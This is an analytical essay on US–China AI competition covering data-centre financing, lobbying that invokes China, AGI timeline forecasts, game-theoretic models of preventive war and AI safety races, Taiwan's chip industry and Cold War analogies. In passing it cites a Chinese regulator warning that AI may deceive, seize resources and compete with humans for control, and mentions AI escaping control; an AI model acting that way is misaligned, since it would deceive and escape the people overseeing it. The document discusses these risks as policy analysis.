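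A small chance of a huge gain can also justify an investment that will probably lose money. Suppose a company spends $100 billion, with a 95% chance of getting back only $80 billion and a 5% chance of earning $1 trillion from AGI. On average it gets back

0.95 × $80 billion + 0.05 × $1,000 billion = $126 billion

GATE recommends such large investments for the same reason. Potlogea and Ho put the world's wages at about $50 trillion a year, and a company that could do even a small part of that work with AI would be very rich.

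The reasoning fails when several companies apply it to the same market. If four companies each believe they have a 40% chance of winning a market that only one can win, their estimates add up to 160%, so at least some of them are too optimistic. Together they will probably build too much, and this could happen even if China had no AI industry.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that promises of AGI attract money because they are vague and refer to a distant future, so nobody can yet show that they are false. He blames venture capitalists' habit of backing many risky companies in the hope that one will succeed spectacularly. This plausibly explains how OpenAI raised its early money, but it explains less about the spending in 2026, because most of it comes from companies with large existing businesses. Their cloud customers are also paying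 for services that already work.

### What governments pay for

The federal government put no money into Stargate, although Trump announced the project at the White House in January 2025. Its first investors were SoftBank of Japan, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl financed the buildings, partly with nearly $10 billion in loans from JPMorgan. Oracle supplies the chips and rents the computing power to OpenAI. The announced $500 billion was a four-year target, not money the partners already had.

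Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directed the Energy Department to combine the computers and scientific data of its national laboratories into a platform for AI research. It compared the effort to the Manhattan Project but provided no new money. In December the department announced about $320 million for related work, which is less than the four companies planned to spend every four hours in 2026.

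Washington also helps in other ways:

- **Land.** In 2025 the Energy Department chose four federal sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, where private developers could build data centres and power plants at their own expense.
- **Loans.** The department lent $1 billion for the restart of the Three Mile Island reactor that will supply Microsoft.
- **Purchases.** In July 2025 the Pentagon offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.
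- **Shares.** The government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised.

Together with the Genesis money, these come to about $11 billion, less than the four companies' spending in an average week of 2026. Tax breaks are worth more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that typical state incentives add $338 million to the value of a 100-megawatt data centre, or about 3% of the total, and that the federal tax break for new equipment adds $61 million. Most of this help therefore comes from American states, which use it to compete with each other for data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to speed up approvals rather than subsidise such a profitable industry.

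The American Prospect's *Silicon Valley Needs Washington After All* (2026) argues that the tech industry, which used to boast of its independence, now needs the government. The industry does need it for permits, export policy and protection from regulation, but the government's direct payments are too small to explain the spending on computing and electricity.

The Chinese state has a larger role. In 2024 the finance ministry and state-owned banks set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion at the time. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan over five years to companies in the AI supply chain, an announcement that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites. The full amount would be nearly $30 billion a year, more than Alibaba's yearly budget. But the bank has only promised this finance, and much of it may go to loans that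 it would have made anyway.

Beijing also influences what companies buy. In late 2025 it reportedly told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips, and some provinces offered to cut electricity bills by up to half for operators that did so. These measures create customers for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers even when Nvidia's chips are better. Profit alone can't easily explain them, since a company that sought only profit would buy the best chips it could get.

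### Testing the motives

The timing of American spending fits customer demand better than it fits rivalry. Americans began to worry about losing an AI race after China published its 2017 plan, but the companies didn't react with a building boom. Their combined capital expenditure hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, even though the US government had just restricted chip sales to China. It rose to about $250 billion in 2024, after ChatGPT had shown that people would pay for AI, and has nearly tripled since.

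DeepSeek's success in January 2025 is a better test. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, because investors feared that companies would need fewer chips to build a good model. If national rivalry drove the spending, investors should have expected a strong Chinese model to lead to more orders for American chips. Over the following months, companies kept raising their budgets and told shareholders that they could not supply all the computing power customers wanted.

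Companies gave the same commercial explanation in 2026. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) found strong demand for AI alongside "monstrous" spending. Companies have obvious reasons to give investors a commercial explanation, and few would tell them that a project was unprofitable but served the country. Still, shareholders can sue a company that misleads them about its business, so reports to shareholders are probably better evidence than speeches in Washington.

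The money comes from private sources. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies' operations produced $498 billion in cash, almost exactly what they invested. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in the same period of 2025. The four companies and Oracle also sold $218 billion of bonds.

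Investors are getting nervous about the spending. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45 billion more than they took in during the third quarter, and the big technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. Meta plans to raise $95 billion with the support of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, all of which sell chips to data centres. When suppliers help customers pay, sales can overstate demand. But we would expect all of this in a commercial boom, and none of the money depends on a government's wish to defeat China.

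When rivalry conflicts with profit, companies seem to favor profit. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and has called export controls "misguided". Lee (2025) complains in *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House* that China is a useful "bogeyman" until American companies want to do business there. The government has been inconsistent too. It has let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which, as Rendall and colleagues point out, a country determined to win a race would hardly do.

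Anthropic is a partial exception, since it supports strict limits on where American technology companies can sell. In a 2026 policy paper, described by The Decoder, it urged Washington to secure America's lead in computing power before authoritarian governments set the rules for AI. Anthropic's leaders have held this view for years and may well be sincere. But Anthropic doesn't sell chips, and the limits hurt its Chinese competitors, so its position doesn't conflict with its commercial interests.

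### China as an argument in Washington

Companies mention China much more when they want something from the government. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, studies this, and one of them summarises the research in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including faster permits for data centres and looser copyright rules. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

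The argument that restraining American technology companies helps China is older than the AI boom. In notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, quoted by Abiri, Mark Zuckerberg warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Opponents of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, said it would let China take the lead. According to Responsible Statecraft, Meta put more than $85 million into the American Edge Project, a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China". More recently, supporters of the industry have used the argument against people who object to data centres. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports a theory that Chinese propaganda is partly responsible for the opposition.

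Companies and investors also spend money on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched the political committee Leading the Future, which has raised more than $100 million. It opposes policies that it says would help China dominate AI. According to Transformer, one of the committee's affiliates spent about $1.8 million on three candidates in the 2026 primaries. Two of them won by wide margins and probably would have won without the money.

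This evidence shows what companies think will persuade politicians, which may have little to do with why they build. Nvidia cites competition with China to argue for selling more chips abroad, Anthropic to argue for selling fewer, and Meta to argue against regulation. The summary of *When the Chips Are Down* accepts that some people who make the argument believe it. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder has supported organisations that influenced Biden's chip controls, so lobbying about China hasn't come only from companies that want to avoid regulation.

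Politicians have their own reasons to listen to AI companies. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said he would define winning as "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). By that definition, every foreign customer of an American AI company is a national victory, so profit and state rivalry are hard to separate as motives. The definition also lets companies present almost anything that raises their sales as a matter of national security.

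Lawmakers sometimes ask companies for something in return. Fortune (2026) reported that the keynote speaker at a technology forum in Washington in March urged companies to accept "some minor constraints" and keep their chips and data centres in the United States. Executives and other politicians at the event also warned about China. Such pressure may influence where companies build, even if customers and investors determine how much they build.

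### What would be built without the rivalry

American companies would probably build most of their data centres even without a foreign rival, because they would still fear each other and cloud customers would still want computing power. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh says the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. But without a foreign rival to point to, the companies might face stricter rules and slower permits, and Washington would find it harder to justify keeping old coal plants open. Construction would then be slower in some places.

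If Nvidia could sell freely to China, the United States might end up with fewer chips. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the third quarter, $60.1 billion of it to the largest cloud companies, according to the German article *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*. Alibaba and Tencent would compete with those companies for the same limited supply, and some chips that now go to Texas or Virginia would go to China.

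Without the rivalry, China's spending would change more than America's. Chinese companies would still build data centres, and could fill them with better chips, but the government would have much less reason to pay for domestic replacements. Huawei and SMIC would have to win customers who could buy Nvidia's products instead. Beijing might still support them, since it wanted a stronger chip industry long before 2022, but probably on a smaller scale. Rivalry therefore explains much of China's investment in chip factories but rather little of America's investment in data centres.

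This comparison leaves out a less visible effect of rivalry on private investors. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that the race has helped make the largest ones seem "too strategically important" to fail. If lenders expect Washington to rescue a company, they will charge it less interest. Cutting the interest rate on the $218 billion of bonds by one percentage point would save only about $2 billion a year, but an implicit promise of rescue could matter much more to an unprofitable AI company that couldn't otherwise borrow.

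### If the investment fell

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investors' mood as one of the most credible reasons computing growth might slow, along with strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy. A fall in spending would hurt the United States more at first. The largest companies' AI spending equals about 2% of American GDP, so halving it would remove demand worth about 1%. The loss to the American economy would be smaller, since much of the money goes on imported equipment. Companies that rely on outside funding would be most at risk, while Microsoft or Alphabet could cut spending and rely on income from its older businesses.

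If the spending collapsed, the buildings and power lines would remain, and someone could buy them cheaply. After the telecoms crash of 2001, internet companies spent years using fibre-optic cables that bankrupt firms had laid. AI chips lose their value much faster than cables do, but America wouldn't lose its lead immediately. At the end of 2025 its chips had about eight times the computing power of China's. Even if America had bought no more chips and China had doubled its stock every year, China would have needed about three years to catch up. Huawei's current production is well short of that pace.

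China would be less exposed to a fall in private investment, because its companies have spent less and state banks can keep lending when private investors pull back. But those banks can also keep financing data centres that nobody uses. A fall in investment would also leave Chinese developers with fewer new American models to learn from. If it happened because customers were disappointed with AI, Beijing's plans to spread the technology through the economy would be set back too.

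Washington would then have to decide whether to step in. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government "backstop" could make it cheaper to borrow for chips. She quickly withdrew the suggestion, and Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI. That position would be harder to hold after a crash than while investors are still paying. Companies would ask for help on the grounds that China was still building, and the administration had already said that if China won, nothing else would matter. If it agreed to help, taxpayers would be paying for data centres that companies had built for profit, and the government would be justifying the expense by rivalry with China.

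## How the belief that AGI is near changes decisions

Whether Washington rescued an AI company after a crash would depend partly on how soon officials expected AGI. The same expectation affects decisions about safety rules, treaties and even war. A government that thinks its rival will have AGI in two years will act on that belief even if the rival is far from building it.

### How far the forecasts differ

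Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects AI companies to soon have what he and his colleagues call an "automated coder". A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group had shortened its forecasts slightly again.

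One of the group's methods is simple enough to check by hand. Kokotajlo guesses that AI lets programmers at the leading companies work twice as fast, which is a gain of 1 over working without it. He expects the gain to double every five months, and thinks an automated coder would correspond to working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. The wait is then

log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. If AI now made programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the wait would be 33 months, only a year longer. So the forecast depends less on how useful AI is today than on whether the doubling continues. Some of the evidence for the doubling comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The forecasters acknowledge that the staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

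All the group's dates assume that development goes as fast as the technology allows, with no government slowing it down. Its members also disagree with each other. Brendan Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute give much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, said 2047. The experts' two answers together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The institute has warned that its median expert seems to be underestimating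 recent progress.

Company leaders tend to give early dates. In forecasts from 2024 and 2025 quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could come "as early as 2026", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said human-level AI was "probably three to five years away". In May 2026, according to The Decoder, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a roughly 60% chance that AI would build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. OpenAI thinks it probably has AGI already.

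One of these forecasts implies that AGI arrived in September 2026, and another that it will arrive in about 2050. Much of the difference comes from how they define AGI, because an AI could replace every programmer at OpenAI and still be a worse lawyer than most lawyers. But the forecasters also disagree about what happens after programming is automated. Kokotajlo expects automated programming to speed up AI research until AI overtakes people at nearly everything else. Anyone who agrees will treat the arrival of the automated coder as the real deadline.

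### What officials seem to expect

Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues note, and Bessent talks as if defeat would be final. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a military AI strategy that treats moving too slowly as riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. None of these statements gives a date for AGI, and Hegseth's strategy would also make sense for a military that only wanted to adopt existing models faster than China does.

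The H200 sales to China and the lack of new money for the Genesis Mission suggest less urgency than the speeches do. Perhaps American officials doubt that AGI is close or that it would be decisive, or perhaps they feel sure of their lead. They may also disagree among themselves, since the Treasury and the Commerce Department have differed over chip controls.

Beliefs about timing can change what officials recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises about the development of an "AGI". The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they took AGI to mean. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

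Chinese officials have described the danger from AI much as Western researchers do. In 2025 the country's cyberspace regulator warned that AI might undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", acquire resources by itself and compete with humans for control, Mint reports. In a September 2026 update, the regulator added that AI was becoming more capable of deception. But the same day, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" meant to hold back a rival. Some engineers at Chinese laboratories said the threat felt distant because they were still trying to catch up.

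Beijing's actions are also consistent with a government that takes AGI seriously but doesn't expect it soon. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, the Communist Party merges China's AI projects and gives them priority for chips by mid-2026. The forecasters concede that this doesn't seem to have happened. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley.

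IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Those who doubt this have little reason to attack an American laboratory. But American results could change their minds, and they would then discover the danger late and have to decide quickly how to respond.

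### Why a declining state might fight now

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argued that states sometimes fail to find one because they have private information about their strength and reasons to lie about it. Another reason he gave is the commitment problem, which also affects Aschenbrenner's offer to China. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell showed that large, rapid shifts in power are a common cause of this problem.

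Suppose two states are dividing something that yields 1 unit of benefit in every period, and that each counts a benefit in the next period as worth 0.9 of the same benefit now. The whole stream is worth

1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10

The winner of a war takes all of it, and war costs each side 1. The first state has a 50% chance of winning today, but its rival is about to acquire a new technology, after which the chance will be only 10%:

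war now = 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4

war later = 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0

If the first state keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole benefit in this period, which is worth 1. After that, its rival can take everything, because fighting later would be worth nothing to the first state. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 and war is worth 4, so the first state attacks.

Both states would be better off with a permanent equal split, worth 5 to each, than with war now, worth 4 to each. But once the rival has the technology, war will be worth 8 to it, so it will demand more than half. The first state knows this and won't trust the rival to keep to the split, even if the rival now intends to honour it.

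If fighting costs the first state 5, war now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 0. The rival can then offer it something in this period, and the first state will accept even though it expects nothing later. With the other numbers unchanged, the first state attacks only if war costs it less than 4.

Slower change also makes war easier to avoid. If the state's chance of winning fell by four percentage points in each of ten periods, a war in the next period would be worth 3.6 to it. Waiting would then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 4.24, slightly more than the 4 from war now, so the states could settle at every step. The risk of war therefore depends partly on whether AI leads to an intelligence explosion or develops like a normal technology.

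The first state also has to believe that the shift is coming. Suppose it thinks the shift might happen, and that otherwise the balance will stay the same. If war costs 1, attacking now becomes attractive once the chance of the shift is above about 17%, and if war costs 3, the chance has to be above 44%. Timing matters too. A state that expects the shift in ten years has no reason to fight this year, because it can wait and may learn that it was wrong. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2028 is therefore much more dangerous than a forecast of 2050, even if everyone agrees on what AGI would do.

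### When both sides have nuclear weapons

The losses from a nuclear war would far exceed the stakes in the example. If the losses were 100, attacking would be worth −95, and almost any settlement would be better. If a country's nuclear weapons would still protect it from a rival with AGI, as Fearon expects, its bargaining position wouldn't collapse.

The commitment problem can still tempt a nuclear power to use smaller attacks, such as the sabotage that MAIM relies on. Suppose that bombing a rival's data centres had the same 50% chance of success as the war in the example, cost 1 directly, and carried some risk of a nuclear war that cost 100. By the rule above, the total cost has to stay below 4:

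1 + 100 × risk of nuclear war < 4

So a government would attack if it put the risk at 2%, but not if it put it at 4%. Nobody can estimate such a risk to within two percentage points, so the decision might depend on which adviser was present.

### Which side would attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider how the prospect of AGI could lead a state to attack a rival to stop it from becoming stronger later. Four things affect how tempting such an attack is: the expected shift in power, how well the available forms of attack would work, what the attacker would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Leaders also count future blackmail by the rival as conflict, so a state may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

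The pressure is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will soon bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead. Clark (2025) concludes in *Import AI 430* that explaining the importance of AGI to politicians could make war more likely, but he doesn't think this risk is a conclusive reason to keep them uninformed.

Burdette and Demelash conclude from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This reverses the usual worry that the country in second place will strike first. One likely reason is that a state with AGI knows the technology works and may have new weapons that let it attack with fewer losses, while the state in second place would be risking war over something nobody has yet built.

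If they are right, the United States would be the most likely attacker, because it is ahead. CNAS recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends that Washington prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Jacob Stokes's CNAS report discusses sabotage, cyberattacks and finally missiles, which he calls the most dangerous option.

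The Chinese reaction was furious. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* compared talk of such strikes to terrorism and warned that such ideas could reach officials through the "revolving door" between think tanks and government. A Chinese planner who reads that Americans are discussing strikes has a new reason to protect data centres, even though Stokes had warned about escalation and CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. If China does add protection, American planners may wonder what it is protecting.

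Burdette and Demelash would make attacks less tempting by making them less effective. If AGI turns out to need enormous amounts of computing, they want developers to disperse it across protected data centres and keep spares. Like Mazarr, they would remove some of the vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is where a belief that AGI is near could most easily affect a war that people already fear, because TSMC makes AI chips there. Beijing claimed the island long before anyone wanted AI chips and would still claim it if they were made elsewhere, but the chips could affect when Beijing acts and what it expects to lose.

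Some people call Taiwan's chip factories a "silicon shield" because a war would probably stop production, and China uses their chips too. These include the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad. Capturing the factories wouldn't help China much, because they depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and engineers who might leave or refuse to work. A war would also badly hurt the world economy and Chinese exporters.

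Export controls weaken this shield. The fewer Taiwanese chips China can buy, the less it loses if production stops. Huawei can rely on SMIC, but the United States would lose most of its supply because Nvidia depends on TSMC. A Chinese leader who wanted to slow an American AGI project could therefore expect a blockade of Taiwan to hurt the United States much more than China. Triolo fears, for roughly this reason, that Beijing might move against the island.

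But a blockade can't remove the chips America already has. At the end of 2025, the United States had an estimated 14 million more H100-equivalents than China. At its 2026 rate of production, Huawei would need about 16 years to make up that difference, even if America bought no more chips.

Chinese leaders would be most tempted to blockade Taiwan if they expected AGI in about three to six years and thought it would take several more generations of Taiwanese chips. If they thought American companies could reach AGI next year with chips already in their data centres, closing TSMC would come too late. If they expected AGI in 2050, they would have decades to build their own chip factories.

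Building chip factories in the United States would make a blockade of Taiwan less damaging to Americans, which should make it less attractive to Beijing. But it would also give Americans one less reason to defend Taiwan, and Chinese leaders might then see a blockade as less risky.

### Speed, safety and knowing who is ahead

Governments usually assume that better intelligence about a rival makes them safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found a reason to doubt it in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), one of the first mathematical models of an AI race. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows it down:

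score = capability − care

The team with the highest score wins, and the chance that its AI is safe equals its level of care. If that level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves everybody with nothing.

Suppose two countries have capabilities that are random numbers between 0 and 1, and each regards a victory by the other as no better than a disaster. If neither knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a care level of 0.5, which gives the winner's AI a 50% chance of being safe. Each country also has a 50% chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.25. Cutting care to 0.4 would raise a country's chance of winning to about 60% but lower its expected payoff to 0.24. Neither country therefore gains by being more reckless, and the chance of disaster stays at 50%.

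Now suppose that both countries know both capabilities. If the leader is ahead by 0.1 and takes more care than 0.1, the follower can overtake it by dropping all precautions. The leader therefore limits its care to 0.1, and the danger is 90%. With a lead of 0.6 the danger would be only 40%, but the average gap between two randomly drawn capabilities is one-third, so the average danger is 67%. The race is more dangerous with this information because countries that know they are close will give up almost all precautions for a small advantage.

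In the model, hostility between the countries also increases the danger. If each country thought a safe victory by the other was half as good as its own, the danger would fall to zero when neither knew the capabilities and to about 42% when both did. The danger is greatest when each country sees no value in the other's victory, which is the view a leader expresses by saying that nothing will matter if the other side wins.

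In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager changed the earlier model's assumption that the higher score always wins. In their model, a lead only improves the chance of winning. Suppose two equal countries both take a care level of 0.5. If the smallest lead guarantees victory, a country that cuts its care to 0.49 nearly doubles its payoff, from 0.25 to 0.49. If the same cut raises its chance of winning only from 50% to 51%, it gains nothing.

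Researchers find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the countries discover that they are close together or far apart. A less decisive race seems more realistic, since luck, espionage and the quality of a country's factories will also affect who benefits from AI. But that isn't reassuring for the United States and China, whose best models are only months apart.

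These results concern information about who is ahead, but information about whether a rival has stopped can have a different effect. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing companies and finds that those facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals do. When they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to give up first. So inspectors who confirmed that both countries had paused a dangerous project could make them safer, while published rankings of their models might make them less safe.

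People may also be less calculating than the models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a simplified race developed AI less safely when they fell behind. If governments behave the same way, believing they are losing could be more dangerous than being tied, and politicians who exaggerate a rival's progress to win support for AI spending also create pressure to drop precautions.

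### Two mistaken estimates

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that he would have the first atomic bomb. Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in August 1939 that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The fear was reasonable because Germany had excellent physicists and a head start.

In June 1942 Roosevelt approved a full-scale effort to build an atomic bomb. That same month German officials decided against one, because they didn't expect a bomb in time to affect the war. The Americans found this out only in late 1944, when investigators following the Allied armies read German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. By then the American project had factories and a budget, and the bomb had possible uses against Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos once he learned that there was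 no German bomb to deter, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

Fear of a "missile gap" began with the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. American intelligence soon estimated that the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the danger in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had brought the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had about four operational launchers, and the United States was well ahead.

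Kennedy's administration expanded its missile programmes anyway, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting that Soviet factories produced missiles like sausages. After American officials announced in October 1961 that the United States was ahead, he had a real gap to close, which was probably one of his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year. AI laboratories also have a reason to boast, because they can raise more money by claiming to be close to AGI.

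In both cases an exaggerated estimate helped to start or expand a programme, and a better estimate didn't stop it. These are famous examples of overestimating a rival, but governments also underestimate rivals. A rule of always assuming that the rival is further behind than it looks would have failed badly in 1949. Three weeks after the first Soviet atomic test in August of that year, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

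The comparison with AI also breaks down in other ways:

- **Counting.** A satellite can photograph a missile launcher. It can photograph a data centre too, but not what the model inside can do, so no picture is likely to settle an argument about an AGI gap.
- **The goal.** By 1942 physicists had a good idea of how a bomb would work and could recognise success when they saw it. AI researchers don't agree on what AGI is or whether present methods lead to it.
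- **Secrecy.** Americans couldn't buy a German reactor to test. They can download many Chinese models, and Chinese companies can use American ones, which makes large errors about released models less likely.
- **Control.** A finished bomb stayed where people put it. If an AI might escape control, a country that races because of a bad estimate risks more than wasted money.

### Acting too early and too late

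No government will know in advance which forecast is right, so it has to compare the two ways of being wrong. Let *E* be the cost of acting when AGI is not near, and *L* the cost of failing to act when it is. If acting in time would avoid the whole of *L*, a government should act when the chance that AGI is near is greater than

*E* ÷ (*E* + *L*)

| | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment** | Chips become obsolete before they earn back their cost | Rivals have already taken the turbines, memory and grid connections |
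| **Safety** | Rules cover the wrong methods and delay useful products | Nobody has tests, inspectors or legal powers ready |
| **Diplomacy** | Governments give up bargaining power to prevent a distant danger | Neither side trusts the other enough to stop |

A government that is unsure about AGI can invest in the grid first and buy chips later. Power lines take years to build, but they can serve a steelworks if the AI boom ends. The drawback is that the country will have fewer chips if AGI comes soon. Frelinger and Mueller think that expecting a lasting first-mover advantage is itself dangerous, and they want the country to keep its long-term options open.

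Hegseth has decided that the risk of adopting AI late outweighs the safety risks of adopting it quickly. RAND (2026) gives a reason to question this, at least for technology that a country has already decided to use. Accidents and misuse reduce the value a country gets from AI, so one that adopts it later but manages the risks better could overtake one that hurried. That argument is weaker if the first mover gains an advantage it can keep. Some safety work, such as training inspectors and writing tests, costs little whether AGI is near or far off, and a government can't do it in the last few weeks before AGI arrives.

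Diplomatic steps also vary in how much they require countries to give up. Washington and Beijing would lose almost nothing from the incident channel they announced in September if AGI never came. A limit on computing would require a large sacrifice, mostly from the country that was ahead. But governments that waited for proof that AGI was near would be negotiating that limit when the pressure to cheat was greatest.

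With invented figures for the losses, the formula shows how people with very different forecasts could agree on some of these steps. If research into inspection methods is a loss of 1 and being without them would be a loss of 99, the research is worth doing at anything above a 1% chance that AGI is near, which many sceptics would accept. A preventive attack requires much more confidence. If attacking a country that was not close to AGI would be a loss of 900, and failing to stop one that was close would be a loss of 100, the attacker would need to be more than 90% sure that the country was close. Even Halstead gives only a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and an attacker would also have to be confident that the rival would turn its AI into a decisive weapon and that bombing would prevent it.
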